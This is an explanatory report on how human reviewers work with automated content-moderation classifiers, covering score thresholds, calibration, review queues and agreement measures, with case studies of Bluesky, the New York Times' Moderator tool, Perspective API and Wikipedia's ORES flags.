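# Human oversight of automated content moderation: how reviewers use ranking scores, decision trees and training

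## How scores, queues and human decisions fit together

Content moderation means deciding which posts, comments, images and accounts a website keeps, restricts or removes under its rules. A few volunteers can read everything on a small forum, but a large platform has too much content for people to read it all. Users of Bluesky, a social network far smaller than the biggest ones, wrote 1.41 billion posts in 2025, according to its transparency report for that year.

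Platforms divide moderation between software and people. Programs called classifiers score every post on how likely it is to belong to a category such as hate speech or nudity. People judge a small share of the posts, some because of their scores and some because users reported them. Social media companies mostly use paid reviewers, while other sites rely on volunteer moderators. A trust-and-safety team writes the rules, builds the review tools and manages the reviewers.

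Human oversight of automated content moderation means that people can check, correct and overrule the software. How well they do this depends on details such as where an engineer set the score cut-off and which post is at the top of the review queue.

### One photo, from upload to appeal

Bluesky's moderation is the easiest to study from outside the company, because Bluesky publishes a running log of its moderation labels and has released code that turns scores into labels. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues used the log and the code to audit more than ten million labels from 2025.

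Suppose a user uploads a photo of body art, painted to look like cuts on an arm. Bluesky sends the image to Hive, a commercial image classifier, which returns 128 scores between 0 and 1, one for each visual category it covers. A rule engine called Automod then compares 16 of those scores with fixed thresholds, a threshold being the score at which something changes. If the self-harm score is 0.96 or higher, the photo gets a "self-harm" label, and by default other users see a warning before they see the picture. The median delay for that label is about ten seconds. If the score is 0.95, nothing happens at all. Either way, a person will normally look at the photo only if someone complains. (Singh and colleagues could not confirm that Bluesky still runs exactly the published rules, but the published code reproduced 311 of the 336 labels they tried it on.)

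Fixed thresholds miss unsafe posts in predictable ways. The same audit found 36 unlabelled image posts that the annotators judged unsafe. In 22 of them, a relevant score was between 0.55 and the threshold. In the other 14, all the high scores were in categories that no Automod rule uses.

Bluesky's staff apply the labels for rudeness, intolerance and threats by hand, a slower process with a median delay that ranges from 8 days for rudeness to 13 for intolerance. Part of this delay is presumably the time before anyone reports the post, and part is the time the post spends in a review queue, the ordered list of posts waiting for a human decision.

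In the painted arm example, the artist appeals and a person looks at the photo. Bluesky says that people review every appeal. Singh and colleagues counted 206,724 reversed labels on posts, mostly of the kinds that software applies. For self-harm labels, the median reversal came 21 hours after the post went up. An appeal can also end in a milder label, such as the one for figurative art with sexual themes, which Bluesky mostly applied when users appealed a classifier's mistake.

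Users never see the last step. Meta's *how enforcement technology works* describes a similar chain. A model makes a prediction, and a separate system then deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to a review team. The technology learns from each human decision, so a reviewer's decision on one post also slightly changes the scores of later ones.

Some systems arrange their thresholds differently from Bluesky. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) analyses a design with two thresholds. Software accepts everything below the lower one, rejects everything above the upper one, and sends the rest to people. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a production system for catching low-quality content with a single threshold. Items above it go to human review, and the system removes nothing on the score alone. Items below it pass, though some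 go to an audit sample. The operators set the threshold based on the share of bad items they can tolerate missing.

### What a score of 0.7 means

A platform can use a classifier's scores to rank posts, worst first, or to estimate how likely each post is to break the rules. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that about 70% of posts that score 0.7 break the rules. A classifier may rank posts well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse.

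Squaring every score from a perfectly calibrated classifier ruins the calibration but leaves the posts in the same order. A reviewer working down the list would therefore notice no difference. However, a rule that removes everything above 0.6 would no longer remove posts that had scored 0.7, because their score would now be 0.49.

Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, ran a cheap commercial model over 142,658 comments that panels of human raters had already judged. The model ranked comments fairly well, scoring a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one about 79% of the time. But where it gave a score of 0.97, on average only 49% of the raters had called the comment toxic. The sample leaned towards disputed comments, but that doesn't explain the mismatch, since calibration was worse on ordinary traffic. Rescaling the scores without changing their order more than halved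 the calibration error on ordinary traffic, but a good deal of it remained.

Calibration matters because it lets a team calculate a removal threshold instead of guessing one. In Yadav's calculation, a wrong removal does harm A and a wrongly kept post does harm B. If a post has probability p of breaking the rules, removing it has an expected harm of (1 − p) × A, and leaving it up has an expected harm of p × B. Removal is therefore less harmful once p is greater than A / (A + B). A team that thinks a wrong removal is four times as bad as a miss should remove posts with a probability above 0.8. With the model Yadav tested, that team would remove comments scoring 0.97, even though about half the raters would have seen nothing toxic in them.

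Vendors don't always supply calibrated scores. *How to select thresholds*, a customer guide from the moderation company Unitary, warns that the company's scores are uncalibrated and advises a separate threshold for each category. Even a well-calibrated score may not measure whether a comment breaks the platform's rules. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one so rude or unreasonable that it is likely to drive someone out of the discussion. A toxicity score, usually a number from 0 to 1, estimates how likely people are to react to a text in that way, but many sites allow such comments.

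Scores are also less reliable on text that differs from the training data. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, trained models on Wikipedia discussions and tested them on comments from news sites. The chance that a toxic comment scored higher than a harmless one fell from about 97% to about 78%. Those models are old, but a platform faces the same kind of shift when its users take up a new topic or new slang.

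*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) suggests that classifiers can be trusted to rank possible hate speech but to do little more. The researchers had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from a single day in 2022 and estimated that 0.29% of tweets were hateful. No threshold on any classifier they tested caught most of the hateful tweets without also catching many harmless ones. Much of the difficulty came from tweets that were offensive but not hateful. However, about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores, which is few enough tweets for people to read.

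### A million posts and 20,000 reviews

An invented example shows how much queue order matters. Suppose that 10,000 of 1,000,000 posts break the rules and staff can review 20,000 posts. Only a reviewer can remove a post, and reviewers are right 90% of the time, both on posts that break the rules and on posts that don't. They could pick posts at random or work down a ranked queue in which 40% of the posts they reach are violations.

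| | Random review | Ranked queue |
|---|---|---|
| Violations that reviewers see | 200 | 8,000 |
| Violations they remove | 180 | 7,200 |
| Harmless posts they remove | 1,980 | 1,200 |
| Violations they see but keep | 20 | 800 |
| Violations nobody sees | 9,800 | 2,000 |

The reviewers and their skill are the same in both columns. Under random review, they take down eleven harmless posts for every bad one because nearly all the posts they see are harmless.

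Precision is the share of removed (or flagged) posts that break the rules. With the ranked queue it is 7,200 out of 8,400, or 86%. Recall is the share of all rule-breaking posts that the system catches, which is 7,200 out of 10,000, or 72%. Accuracy is the share of decisions that match a reference answer, usually an expert's, and for these reviewers it is 90%. Accuracy over the whole million posts is 99.6%, but this figure is much less useful because a platform that removed nothing would still score 99%.

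The 40% is generous. Based on figures from Tonneau and colleagues, the top 3.2% of a million tweets would be 32,000 tweets, of which about 1,450, or fewer than one in twenty, would be hateful. Reviewers who are right 90% of the time would remove roughly 1,300 of those, along with about 3,050 tweets that aren't hateful. This is a good reason to have more than one person review each tweet. Tonneau and colleagues budgeted for three reviewers per tweet when they simulated a queue like this. If the majority decides and the three err independently, accuracy rises from 90% to 97%, and wrong removals fall to about 860. Three people who had the same training probably don't err independently, so the real gain would be smaller.

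Reviewing the highest-scoring posts first suits a platform where only people can remove posts. Where software decides on every post that people don't review, reviewers may do more good on the posts the classifier is least sure about. Kivlichan and colleagues compared the two orders and found that sending people the posts with scores nearest 0.5 gave better overall results across the models and staffing levels they tried.

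Their simulation had a moderator who never errs, though. In that case the arithmetic is simple: combined accuracy equals the model's own accuracy, plus the share of posts under review multiplied by the share of those posts that the model had wrong. Put in a reviewer who is right 90% of the time and review pays only where the model is wrong more than 10% of the time. Below that, the person adds more errors than they fix. (On really easy posts reviewers surely do better than 90%, so the exact break-even point will vary.)

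The 20,000 decisions then become training data, so the choice of posts matters here too. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *TAR on Social Media*, borrowed a method from lawyers who search large document collections, in which the model is retrained after each batch of decisions and used to select the next. In simulations on two sets of labelled comments, this cut the cost of finding 80% of the violating comments by 20% to 55%. For a common kind of violation, uncertain posts made better training material than the highest-scoring ones, which were too much alike. For rare kinds, the choice hardly mattered. Meta has reported a similar problem in practice, with reviewers spending too much time on mild or plainly harmless posts and many of their decisions doing little to improve the technology.

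Mistakes also go into the training data. In the ranked-queue example, 1,200 of the 8,400 removals are wrong, so one in seven posts labelled as violations in the next classifier's training data is not a violation. The 980,000 unreviewed posts supply no human labels. If the classifier gives low scores to a whole type of abuse, this loop will not correct the error unless users report the abuse or staff check some low-scoring posts at random.

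### Measuring it without knowing the answer

A real platform doesn't know how many posts violate its rules. It can estimate precision by having experts re-review a random sample of removals. Recall is harder to estimate because someone has to review the posts that stayed up, where violations are rare.

Singh and colleagues reviewed a sample of 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled and agreed with the labels on 83.7% of them. They also reviewed 1,000 random posts and considered 27 unsafe. Bluesky had labelled six of these, a recall of 22%, though 27 posts are too few for a reliable percentage. Still, all six carried automatic labels, and Bluesky had labelled none of the 17 violations in the categories that staff label by hand.

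Appeals offer an easier check. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta with no data of its own, treats the number of successful appeals as a minimum for the number of wrong removals. If a platform removes a million posts and later reverses 47,000 of those removals, at least 4.7% were wrong by its own standard, so a platform that had promised an error rate of 3% has missed its target. This holds even if the people who appeal are unrepresentative, because counting errors among the other removals could only raise the figure. However, the platform must have reversed the removals because they were wrong, not as goodwill gestures or in response to new evidence. A low count is weak evidence of accuracy, because a platform can get one by making appeals hard to win.

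### Consistency, and why 90% agreement may be poor

Consistency is how often different reviewers, or one reviewer at different times, decide the same case the same way. The obvious measure is the share of posts on which two reviewers agree. When most posts are fine, that share can be high even if the reviewers rarely agree on which posts break the rules.

Say two reviewers judge the same 100 posts, each keeps 90, and they agree on 90. It sounds good. But each removed 10 posts, and only 5 of those were the same posts. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this by asking how much of the agreement chance alone would produce:

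κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who each keep 90% of posts at random will both keep a post 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both remove it 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so chance agreement is 0.82. If observed agreement is 0.90, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

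Real data show the same thing. The two main annotators in the Bluesky audit agreed on 91.35% of posts, hardly more than the invented pair, but their kappa was 0.80. Half of their posts came from the labelled sample, so "unsafe" was a common answer and chance agreement was much lower. For scams, which are rare, Tonneau and colleagues found raw agreement above 97%, but kappa (in a version for more than two annotators) averaged only 0.25 across languages.

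### The reference answer is somebody's judgement

Accuracy, precision and recall all depend on a reference answer that a person supplied. In the Bluesky audit, the researchers supplied it themselves, and they read replies without the conversation above them. They agreed with Bluesky's labels on 91% of top-level posts but only 72% of replies, and on about half of the posts labeled "rude". Bluesky may have been wrong about the other half, or its moderators may have seen an exchange that the researchers hadn't.

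More careful labelling helps, but it doesn't eliminate disagreement. Tonneau and colleagues used trained native speakers and a written codebook, yet agreement on whether tweets were hateful, offensive or neutral was still only 0.50 (kappa). *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser, 2020) notes that some messages labelled as hate speech in one research dataset would not meet the definitions used for others. It also cites van Aken and colleagues, who in 2018 questioned 10% to 15% of the human labels in two widely used datasets.

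Sometimes the text alone isn't enough to decide whether a post is hate speech. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) examines reclaimed slurs, which members of an insulted group use among themselves. For most of the slurs, annotators were less likely to call a text hate speech when they assumed its writer belonged to the group. Perspective API gave each of the study's texts containing the n-word an identity-attack score of at least 0.40.

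One response to disagreement among raters is to use the share who call a comment toxic as its score, as Yadav does. A comment that half the raters call toxic then scores 0.5, which Yadav reads as a split over values, not as a 50% chance that the comment is truly toxic. This is an honest way to record disagreement, but the platform must still decide whether to remove the post. In practice, platforms let their own experts or auditors decide, and the "correct" decision comes to mean the one their auditors would make. Agarwal and colleagues warn that if the software, the appeal reviewers and the auditors all misapply a rule in the same way, measured precision goes up and successful appeals go down, so the platform's moderation looks better than it is.

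### Where reviewers get help, or get misled

The 90% reviewer accuracy in the example is an invented figure. Real reviewers' accuracy varies with the posts they see, the information on their screens and their training.

The queue determines which posts reviewers see. If the share of violations in it rises from 40% to 45%, the same reviewers remove 8,100 violations instead of 7,200, and 1,100 harmless posts instead of 1,200. Some platforms also rank posts by expected harm, so that a dangerous post many people will see comes before a mild one that few will.

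Decision support is anything the reviewer's screen adds to the post itself, such as a score, a highlighted phrase or an explanation. It can also be a flag, which marks a post that software or a user thinks may break the rules, or a decision tree, a written sequence of questions whose answers lead to a decision. Decision support can draw attention to something the reviewer would have missed, but it can also cause automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. At the extreme, a reviewer removes everything in the queue just because it is there. In the example, that would mean 8,000 correct removals and 12,000 wrong ones. Recall would rise from 72% to 80%, so a team that watched only recall would think the reviewers had improved.

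Training can raise reviewers' accuracy above 90%. At 95%, the same queue yields 7,600 correct removals and 600 wrong ones, half as many wrong removals as at 90%. But training can also spread an error. If a trainer misreads the rule on satire, all the reviewers in the session may misjudge satire in the same way, and their kappa will still be high because it measures how much they agree.

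## The New York Times: approving comments in batches by score

The New York Times checks readers' comments before publishing them, and until 2017 people read almost every one. According to Digiday's *How The New York Times moderates 12,000 comments a day*, the community desk had 14 part-time and full-time reviewers for about 12,000 comments a day, or more than 850 each if all 14 worked every day. The paper could open comments on only about 10% of its articles, and it usually closed them after about 24 hours.

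The decisions were also complicated. A commenter could write about liberal "snowflakes" in general but couldn't call another commenter one, and the desk never allowed "Orange Menace". New reviewers took a year to become proficient.

In June 2017 the Times introduced Moderator, a tool it built with Jigsaw, a technology incubator owned by Google's parent company. Bassey Etim, who ran the desk, told Poynter (2017) that the paper would soon have comments on a quarter of its articles and hoped to reach 80%. The other 20% would probably stay closed regardless of the software, including breaking news that invites readers to guess who committed a crime and obituaries of notorious people.

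### How batch approval works

Moderator's model was trained on 16 million comments that Times staff had approved or rejected over ten years. It estimates the chance that the paper's reviewers would reject a new comment. This isn't quite a toxicity score, because the Times also rejects comments that are polite but incoherent or empty. Jigsaw later released classifiers trained only on Times comments. One scores the overall chance of rejection, and seven others score possible reasons: attacks on the author, attacks on another commenter, incoherence, inflammatory language, obscenity, spam and lack of substance.

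Nieman Lab's *The New York Times, with a little help from automation, is aiming* (2017) describes how the desk used the scores. Moderator plots the waiting comments as dots on a histogram by their chance of rejection. A reviewer picks a possible threshold, say 20%, and reads comments just below it, such as those between 17% and 20%. If the mistakes there are tolerable, the desk can set a rule that approves everything from 0 to 20%. People then handle the comments above the threshold.

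The reviewer can skip most of the batch because the model has ranked the comments. If the ranking is good, the riskiest comments in the batch are just below the threshold. So if reviewers would reject 3% of that band, the share they would reject in the whole batch should be below 3%. This works even if the scores are badly calibrated. If they were perfectly calibrated, reviewers would want to reject nearly one in five comments in the 17–20% band. If a desk approves that band, either its scores overstate the risk or it is willing to publish a fair number of comments it would rather reject.

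The number of comments the reviewer reads also matters. A reviewer who reads 100 comments from the band and finds nothing wrong can be fairly confident only that the true rejection rate there is below about 3%. A batch of 1,500 could still contain up to about 45 bad comments.

Etim's team counted mistakes and also considered how each kind would affect the discussion and readers' view of the Times. They chose how much to automate section by section, and could leave some sections entirely to human moderators.

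The band check can miss bad comments with very low scores, such as those containing new insults. Etim pointed out that the Times had no record of "orange menace" needing to be rejected, so the model had no examples to learn from. Roberts (2017) reports in *New York Times Opens Up Comments With Google-backed AI* that in trials the tool missed some modern slurs but treated "life's a bitch" as toxic. A comment with an unfamiliar slur might score 2%, and a reviewer who reads only the 17–20% band would never see it. Reviewers can look for such comments by also reading some from the bottom of the histogram.

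### One day's test

The Verge's *Alphabet is helping The New York Times automatically flag offensive comments* reports Etim's figures for a single day in May 2017. Readers submitted more than 8,300 comments to the opinion section that day. Approving every comment that scored 10% or lower would have published about 1,500 of them, and reviewers would have flagged 22 of those, or about 1.5%.

That is a good result. If reviewers normally rejected a fifth of opinion comments (a figure invented for illustration), they would reject about 300 of a random 1,500, rather than 22.

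The batch is only 18% of the day's comments, so people still have to review the other 6,800. At the same hypothetical rejection rate, about 5,160 of those would be publishable. The test counted the bad comments that would be approved in the batch, but not the good comments left out of it. On a site that closes most discussions after a day, a good comment that waits until evening has missed much of the conversation.

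Rajadesingan (2026), in *Shifting Gatekeeping Practices and Audience Engagement Under AI-Assisted Comment Moderation*, ran the public Times-trained classifiers on 120,000 published comments, all on articles about contentious issues such as abortion and gun rights. Half the comments dated from before the trials of the new tool, when Times staff reviewed and approved comments by hand. The classifier for likely rejection scored 27% of these older comments above 0.5. The Times's own model may differ from the public one, but if it is similar, rejecting every comment above 0.5 would have excluded more than a quarter of the comments reviewers chose to publish on those articles. Approving low-scoring comments in batches therefore looks much safer than rejecting high-scoring ones in batches.

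The Verge's article describes the 22 mistakes as not far from what people might have made anyway, but gives no human error rate. The Times could have measured one by having a second reviewer read 1,500 comments that a colleague had already approved, without telling the reviewer about the approval. If the reviewer rejected 40, the software's 22 mistakes would be an excellent result, but if the reviewer rejected 5, the software would be letting through about four times as many mistakes as people do.

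### What reviewers do with the scores

For *Reporting the Community Beat*, McInnis, Ajmani and colleagues (2021) interviewed seven Times discussion moderators more than two years after the launch. Five worked on the main community team and had moderated there for 6 to 12 years. All seven felt strongly that the tool had improved their work and let the paper open more articles to comments.

Reviewers did more than approve batches. They rejected comments with high scores, but also searched among them for ones that didn't deserve rejection. One described looking at a comment scored at 98% that didn't even contain a swear word, and wondering why the software had scored it so high. Sometimes there was a good reason for vulgar language, as when readers quoted Donald Trump's description of some countries, which the Times itself had printed, and reviewers had to allow for that.

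Reviewers searched the low-scoring comments for trolls. Some people changed one word of a rejected comment and posted it again. Others submitted the same comment about five times, hoping a reviewer would reject one copy and miss the rest. A classifier that scores each comment separately cannot detect such resubmissions. Reviewers could spend about four or five minutes on this search before returning to the queue.

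Reader flags helped, but reviewers learned to question them. Some readers flagged any comment that mentioned a poor poll result for their candidate.

One reviewer called the hardest comments the "sticky middle". For example, calling Trump a liar was acceptable as part of a substantive point, but not as the whole comment. Reviewers asked colleagues about such cases in one of two chat channels, one for news and one for opinion. If the team needed a ruling, a senior editor joined the discussion and emailed the decision to everyone if the case warranted it. The whole team also met every month to discuss borderline cases until they had a common standard again.

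This is probably a large part of how the desk stayed consistent, and the software can't do it for them. It may even work against them, because a model trained on ten years of decisions learns an average of the standards used over that time. When the team changes a standard in a monthly meeting, the scores don't reflect the change until someone retrains the model.

The interviews are good evidence of how the team worked but weak evidence of how well it moderated comments. The participants were volunteers describing their own routines from memory, and the researchers couldn't study the tool or see the internal guidelines. Nobody measured whether seeing a score of "98%" makes a reviewer more likely to reject a comment, though researchers have measured a similar effect for flags on Wikipedia.

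### A quarter of articles, not 80%

Rajadesingan's data contradict McInnis and colleagues' statement that the Times opened comments on almost all articles in 2017. He collected 79,824 news articles from 12 months in the three years before the trials and from the matching months four years later. After adjusting for factors such as an article's length and its page in the print edition, he estimated that the share with comments rose from 12% to 27% for articles on contentious social issues and from 9% to 25% for the rest. The Times reached its first target of a quarter and then seems to have stayed there.

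Some arithmetic suggests why. At launch, the tool was automatically approving about 20% of comments. If people can read 12,000 comments a day and software handles 20% of the total, the desk can handle 15,000, an increase of a quarter. But the number of open articles was supposed to increase eightfold. If comments had increased as much, to 96,000 a day, software would have had to decide 84,000 of them, or nearly 88%. The real requirement was surely lower, since the desk had presumably opened the liveliest articles first and new ones would attract fewer comments, but it was still far more than the 10% threshold delivered in the May test.

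The biggest increases came in sections such as Crosswords & Games, Real Estate and Automobiles. This fits Etim's plan to automate moderation where reviewers rarely reject comments. Contentious articles gained less, perhaps because people still had to check facts in the comments.

The quality of published comments on contentious issues hardly changed. None of the nine measures that Rajadesingan compared moved by more than 1.2 percentage points, although the share of toxic comments rose from 1.9% to 2.9%. This is only partly reassuring, because most of the classifiers that supplied the measures were trained on Times reviewers' decisions, as Moderator was, and may well rate as acceptable the same types of comment that Moderator wrongly approves. The classifiers were also fairly rough. On human-labelled samples, the one for inflammatory comments was right 71% to 73% of the time.

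The data also cannot prove that the tool caused the increase in articles open to comments. The study had no comparison site, and the Times gained subscribers rapidly over the same years, which gave it other reasons to invest in comments.

In 2026 the Times still opens comments only on selected articles because of staffing constraints, according to its help page, *The Comments Section*. Readers can request comments on articles that don't have them. Staff moderate with the help of unnamed "technology", which may or may not still be Moderator. Comments appear more slowly in the evenings and at weekends, so the speed of moderation evidently still depends on staff.

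### What Perspective's score measures

Few sites have 16 million moderation decisions of their own to train a model on, and many used Perspective, a free general-purpose service that Jigsaw launched in 2017. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 research papers that used or studied the service, and its findings are relevant to anyone who moderates with Perspective scores.

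Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude or unreasonable and also likely to drive people away. The people who labelled the training data needed only one of these conditions to call a comment toxic, so the score also covers some comments that are rude but wouldn't drive anyone away.

Jigsaw also adjusted the scores to a test set in which half the comments were toxic, unlike in real discussions. Suppose a comment that scores 0.7 has exactly a 70% chance of being toxic in the test set, which means odds of 0.7 to 0.3, or about 2.3 to 1. On a site where only 5% of comments are toxic, the starting odds are 5 to 95 instead of 1 to 1. Multiplying 2.3 by 5/95 gives odds of about 0.12 to 1, so a comment that scores 0.7 on that site has about an 11% chance of being toxic, not the 70% a site owner might assume from the score.

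Perspective scores a text without its context, and Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that it processes only the first 501 characters. It also makes more mistakes with some people's language than with others'. In Jigsaw's own early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic because it named an identity. Jigsaw published this failure and later ran a public competition on the problem. Later studies found that Perspective disproportionately flagged African-American English, LGBTQ content and reclaimed slurs. It also missed much of the hatred that people express indirectly. It gave one abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.

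With batch approval, errors like these make a harmless comment in African-American English more likely to score above the threshold and wait for review, while the Hindi insult is approved with the batch at any threshold above 0.10. Outsiders can't establish why the scores differ, because Jigsaw didn't document who labelled the data. Moderator learned from the Times's own decisions, so it may have different biases.

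### A fixed threshold on moving scores

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, usually for good reasons, since slurs and coded language change. But users couldn't choose to stay on an old version, and Jigsaw didn't announce every update. Hartmann and colleagues report that when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored a well-known collection of text snippets in 2023, around 10,000 snippets that had counted as toxic no longer did, while only 232 went from non-toxic to toxic. The number labelled toxic fell by 49%, although the texts had not changed.

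If a site sends every comment above a fixed score to reviewers, an update like that could halve its queue, and its managers might wrongly conclude that users were behaving better. The new scores might well be more accurate, but the same threshold would no longer send the same comments to reviewers.

Batch approval fails less visibly. If an update pushed another 1,500 comments in the Times's test below the 10% threshold, and reviewers would have rejected 5% of them, that would add 75 bad comments to the original 22. The error rate would rise from 1.5% to 3.2% without anyone changing a setting, and staff might even welcome the change because the software was saving them more work.

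A small forum that installs a filter and forgets about it would miss a change in scores that a desk repeating the band check every week would probably notice. A Perspective plug-in for Discourse, a program for running forums, comes with default thresholds for this kind of user. An easy safeguard is to keep a few hundred comments with known human decisions, rescore them regularly and reconsider the threshold whenever their scores change.

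Perspective will close on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes this to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool, and offers no direct help with moving to another service. For a site that depends on Perspective, switching classifiers is like an extreme case of retraining, because a score of 0.7 from one has no fixed relation to 0.7 from another. With some replacements, scores could also shift again after the switch. OpenAI's moderation service, for example, lets users request the "latest" model, which may change without any action on their part. A site that runs a downloadable model can keep the same version until it decides to switch.

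The safest way to switch scoring systems is to score the same few thousand comments with both, have reviewers judge a sample, and pick a new threshold that lets through about the same share of bad comments as the old one. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, which will help researchers compare systems later, but a site's own comments are a better guide to its threshold. Sites have until the end of December to collect the old system's scores for their comments.

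## Wikipedia: what a flag does to a moderator's decision

On Wikipedia, unlike at the Times, researchers have been able to measure how a classifier's output affects moderators' decisions, because the site keeps a public record of edits and who undid them.

Wikipedia publishes edits at once and moderates them afterwards. Volunteers look through recent edits and revert the bad ones, which means restoring the page to its earlier version. Ordinary users do most of this work. Halfaker and Geiger (2019), in *ORES*, counted about 290,000 edits a day across all languages and calculated that checking them at ten a minute would take 483 hours of work a day. They estimated that a reasonably good classifier could cut this work by 90% and still show moderators almost all the blatant vandalism.

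### How ORES scores an edit

ORES (Objective Revision Evaluation Service) is a scoring service from the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia. Its "damaging" model scores each edit from 0 to 1, usually in about a second. The model learned mainly from edits that volunteers had labelled by whether they damaged the article and whether their author meant well. Intent matters because many damaging edits are beginners' mistakes. According to Techdirt (2020), Halfaker, who led the project, saw ORES less as a way to police edits than to help experienced editors guide well-meaning newcomers.

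The model uses features of the edit, such as the number of informal words it contains. On Italian Wikipedia, ORES tended to treat corrections to the verb "ha" as vandalism because its list of informal words included "ha", which is laughter in English but a form of "to have" in Italian. Italian volunteers noticed the pattern within hours of starting a list of false alarms, and the developers removed "ha" from the Italian list of informal words.

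The volunteers who labelled edits couldn't see who had made them, to guard against prejudice. But the model uses information about the editor. Halfaker and Geiger had ORES score the same edit twice, changing only whether its author had an account. The score was 6.1% for a registered editor and 8.8% for an unregistered one.

### Three flags with different thresholds

Moderators see the results on Wikipedia's Recent Changes page, through the RCFilters add-on. It puts a coloured mark beside an edit whose score is above a threshold: yellow for "maybe damaging", orange for "likely damaging" and red for "very likely damaging". Moderators can also hide everything below a chosen level. By default they see only the orange and red marks.

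About 5% of edits to the English Wikipedia have problems, according to *Help:New filters for edit review/Quality and Intent Filters*, a help page for MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia. The lowest filter catches 82% of those, but only 15% of the edits it flags have a problem. So out of 1,000 edits, a moderator who uses it reads about 270 and can find 41 of the 50 bad ones. More than 90% of the edits the highest filter flags have problems, but it catches only about five of the 50.

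The same flag can perform very differently in another language. The "likely" filter catches 34% of problem edits on English Wikipedia and 91% on Polish Wikipedia. Polish Wikipedia therefore has no "maybe" filter.

ORES also has a good solution to the problem Perspective's users had when scores changed but their thresholds stayed fixed. A tool can query ORES for a threshold that meets a target, such as leaving moderators the fewest edits to read while still catching 75% of the damaging ones. When the developers release a new version of the model, the Recent Changes software detects the new version number and queries ORES again.

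### Comparing edits on either side of a threshold

Moderators revert flagged edits more often than unflagged ones, but this alone says nothing about the flags, because flagged edits are worse on average. TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2021), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, got round this with a method called regression discontinuity. (Halfaker is the same person who led ORES.)

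If the yellow threshold is 0.300, an edit that scores 0.301 gets a yellow flag and one that scores 0.299 doesn't, although they are almost equally likely to be damaging. Without flags, the chance of a revert should rise smoothly with the score. If it jumps at 0.300, the cause must be something that changes at exactly that score, most likely the flag.

The researchers studied 23 language editions from January 2019 to March 2020. They took edits within 0.03 of a threshold, left out edits by bots, and counted a revert if another user undid the edit within 48 hours. Even within that narrow window, higher-scoring edits are slightly worse, so the researchers modelled the trend on each side of the threshold and measured the gap between the two trends where they meet it. These are the results, as modelled for English Wikipedia:

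| Flag | Chance of a revert just below the threshold | Just above |
|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | 5.6% | 17% |
| Likely damaging | 25% | 47% |
| Very likely damaging | 73% | 80% |

The first flag roughly triples the chance of a revert, and the second nearly doubles it. The result for the third flag is weaker evidence about human moderators' decisions, because bots on some editions automatically revert edits above the highest threshold.

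### A second study with much smaller jumps

Wang and Zhu (2022), in *How are ML-Based Online Content Moderation Systems Actually Used?*, applied the same design and 0.03 window to 17 language editions, using edits from 2019 and 2020. They also checked that other features of the edits, such as length and number of links, didn't jump at the thresholds, which supports the method.

The second study also found that flags increase reverts, but by far less. The "maybe" flag multiplied the odds of a revert by about 3.4 in the first study and about 1.02 in the second. The "very likely" flag multiplied them by 1.5 in the first and 1.2 in the second, which put the increase at about three percentage points. In a blog post also called *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, TeBlunthuis says the follow-up replicated much of the original work, which is fair for the direction of the effect but not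 for its size.

The results may differ partly because the first study combined unlike communities. Wang and Zhu found that the "maybe" flag multiplied the odds of a revert by about 3.5 in small editions, close to the original result, but reverts are so rare there that this was an increase of only about 2.4 percentage points. The flag had almost no effect in medium and large editions. The first study's model assumed that a flag multiplies the odds by the same amount in every edition, and it combined that shared effect with English Wikipedia's own revert rate to get the percentages in the table. If the "maybe" flag works mainly in small editions, the jump from 5.6% to 17% is too big for English Wikipedia. It would also be odd for the yellow flag to have the largest effect on the odds in a big community where moderators don't see it by default.

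Another possible cause is that the thresholds changed over time. TeBlunthuis and colleagues worked out which threshold was in force when each edit was made, whereas Wang and Zhu's equations have a single threshold for each flag in each edition. If some of those single thresholds were out of date for part of the period, some edits would have been placed on the wrong side of the threshold, and the jump would have looked smaller than it was. TeBlunthuis and colleagues also sampled edits from soon after each edition got the system, when moderators may have been paying more attention to a new tool.

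Flags seem to increase reverts, but for a large Wikipedia edition the increase could be anywhere from a few points or less to about twenty.

### Attention or judgement?

A flag could increase reverts by leading moderators to look at edits they would otherwise have missed, or by making them more suspicious of edits they would have looked at anyway.

A flag could triple the number of reverts in two different ways, as an example with invented numbers shows. Without the flag, moderators open 20 of 100 edits near the yellow threshold and revert 28% of those, or 5.6 edits. With the flag, they might open 60 and still revert 28%, or open the same 20 and revert 84%. Either way, they revert 16.8 edits. In the first case, the moderators have kept their standards and checked more edits. In the second, they have read nothing extra and have tripled their revert rate because of the flag, which looks a lot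 like automation bias.

Revert counts can't distinguish these cases, and TeBlunthuis accepts that flagged edits are both more visible and apparently more likely to be damaging. Wang and Zhu found some indirect evidence that flags work by drawing attention. The two lower flags had more effect on articles with few active editors, where a bad edit is more likely to go unnoticed. Filters also affect what moderators notice, since a moderator who hides unflagged edits never sees the one that scored 0.299.

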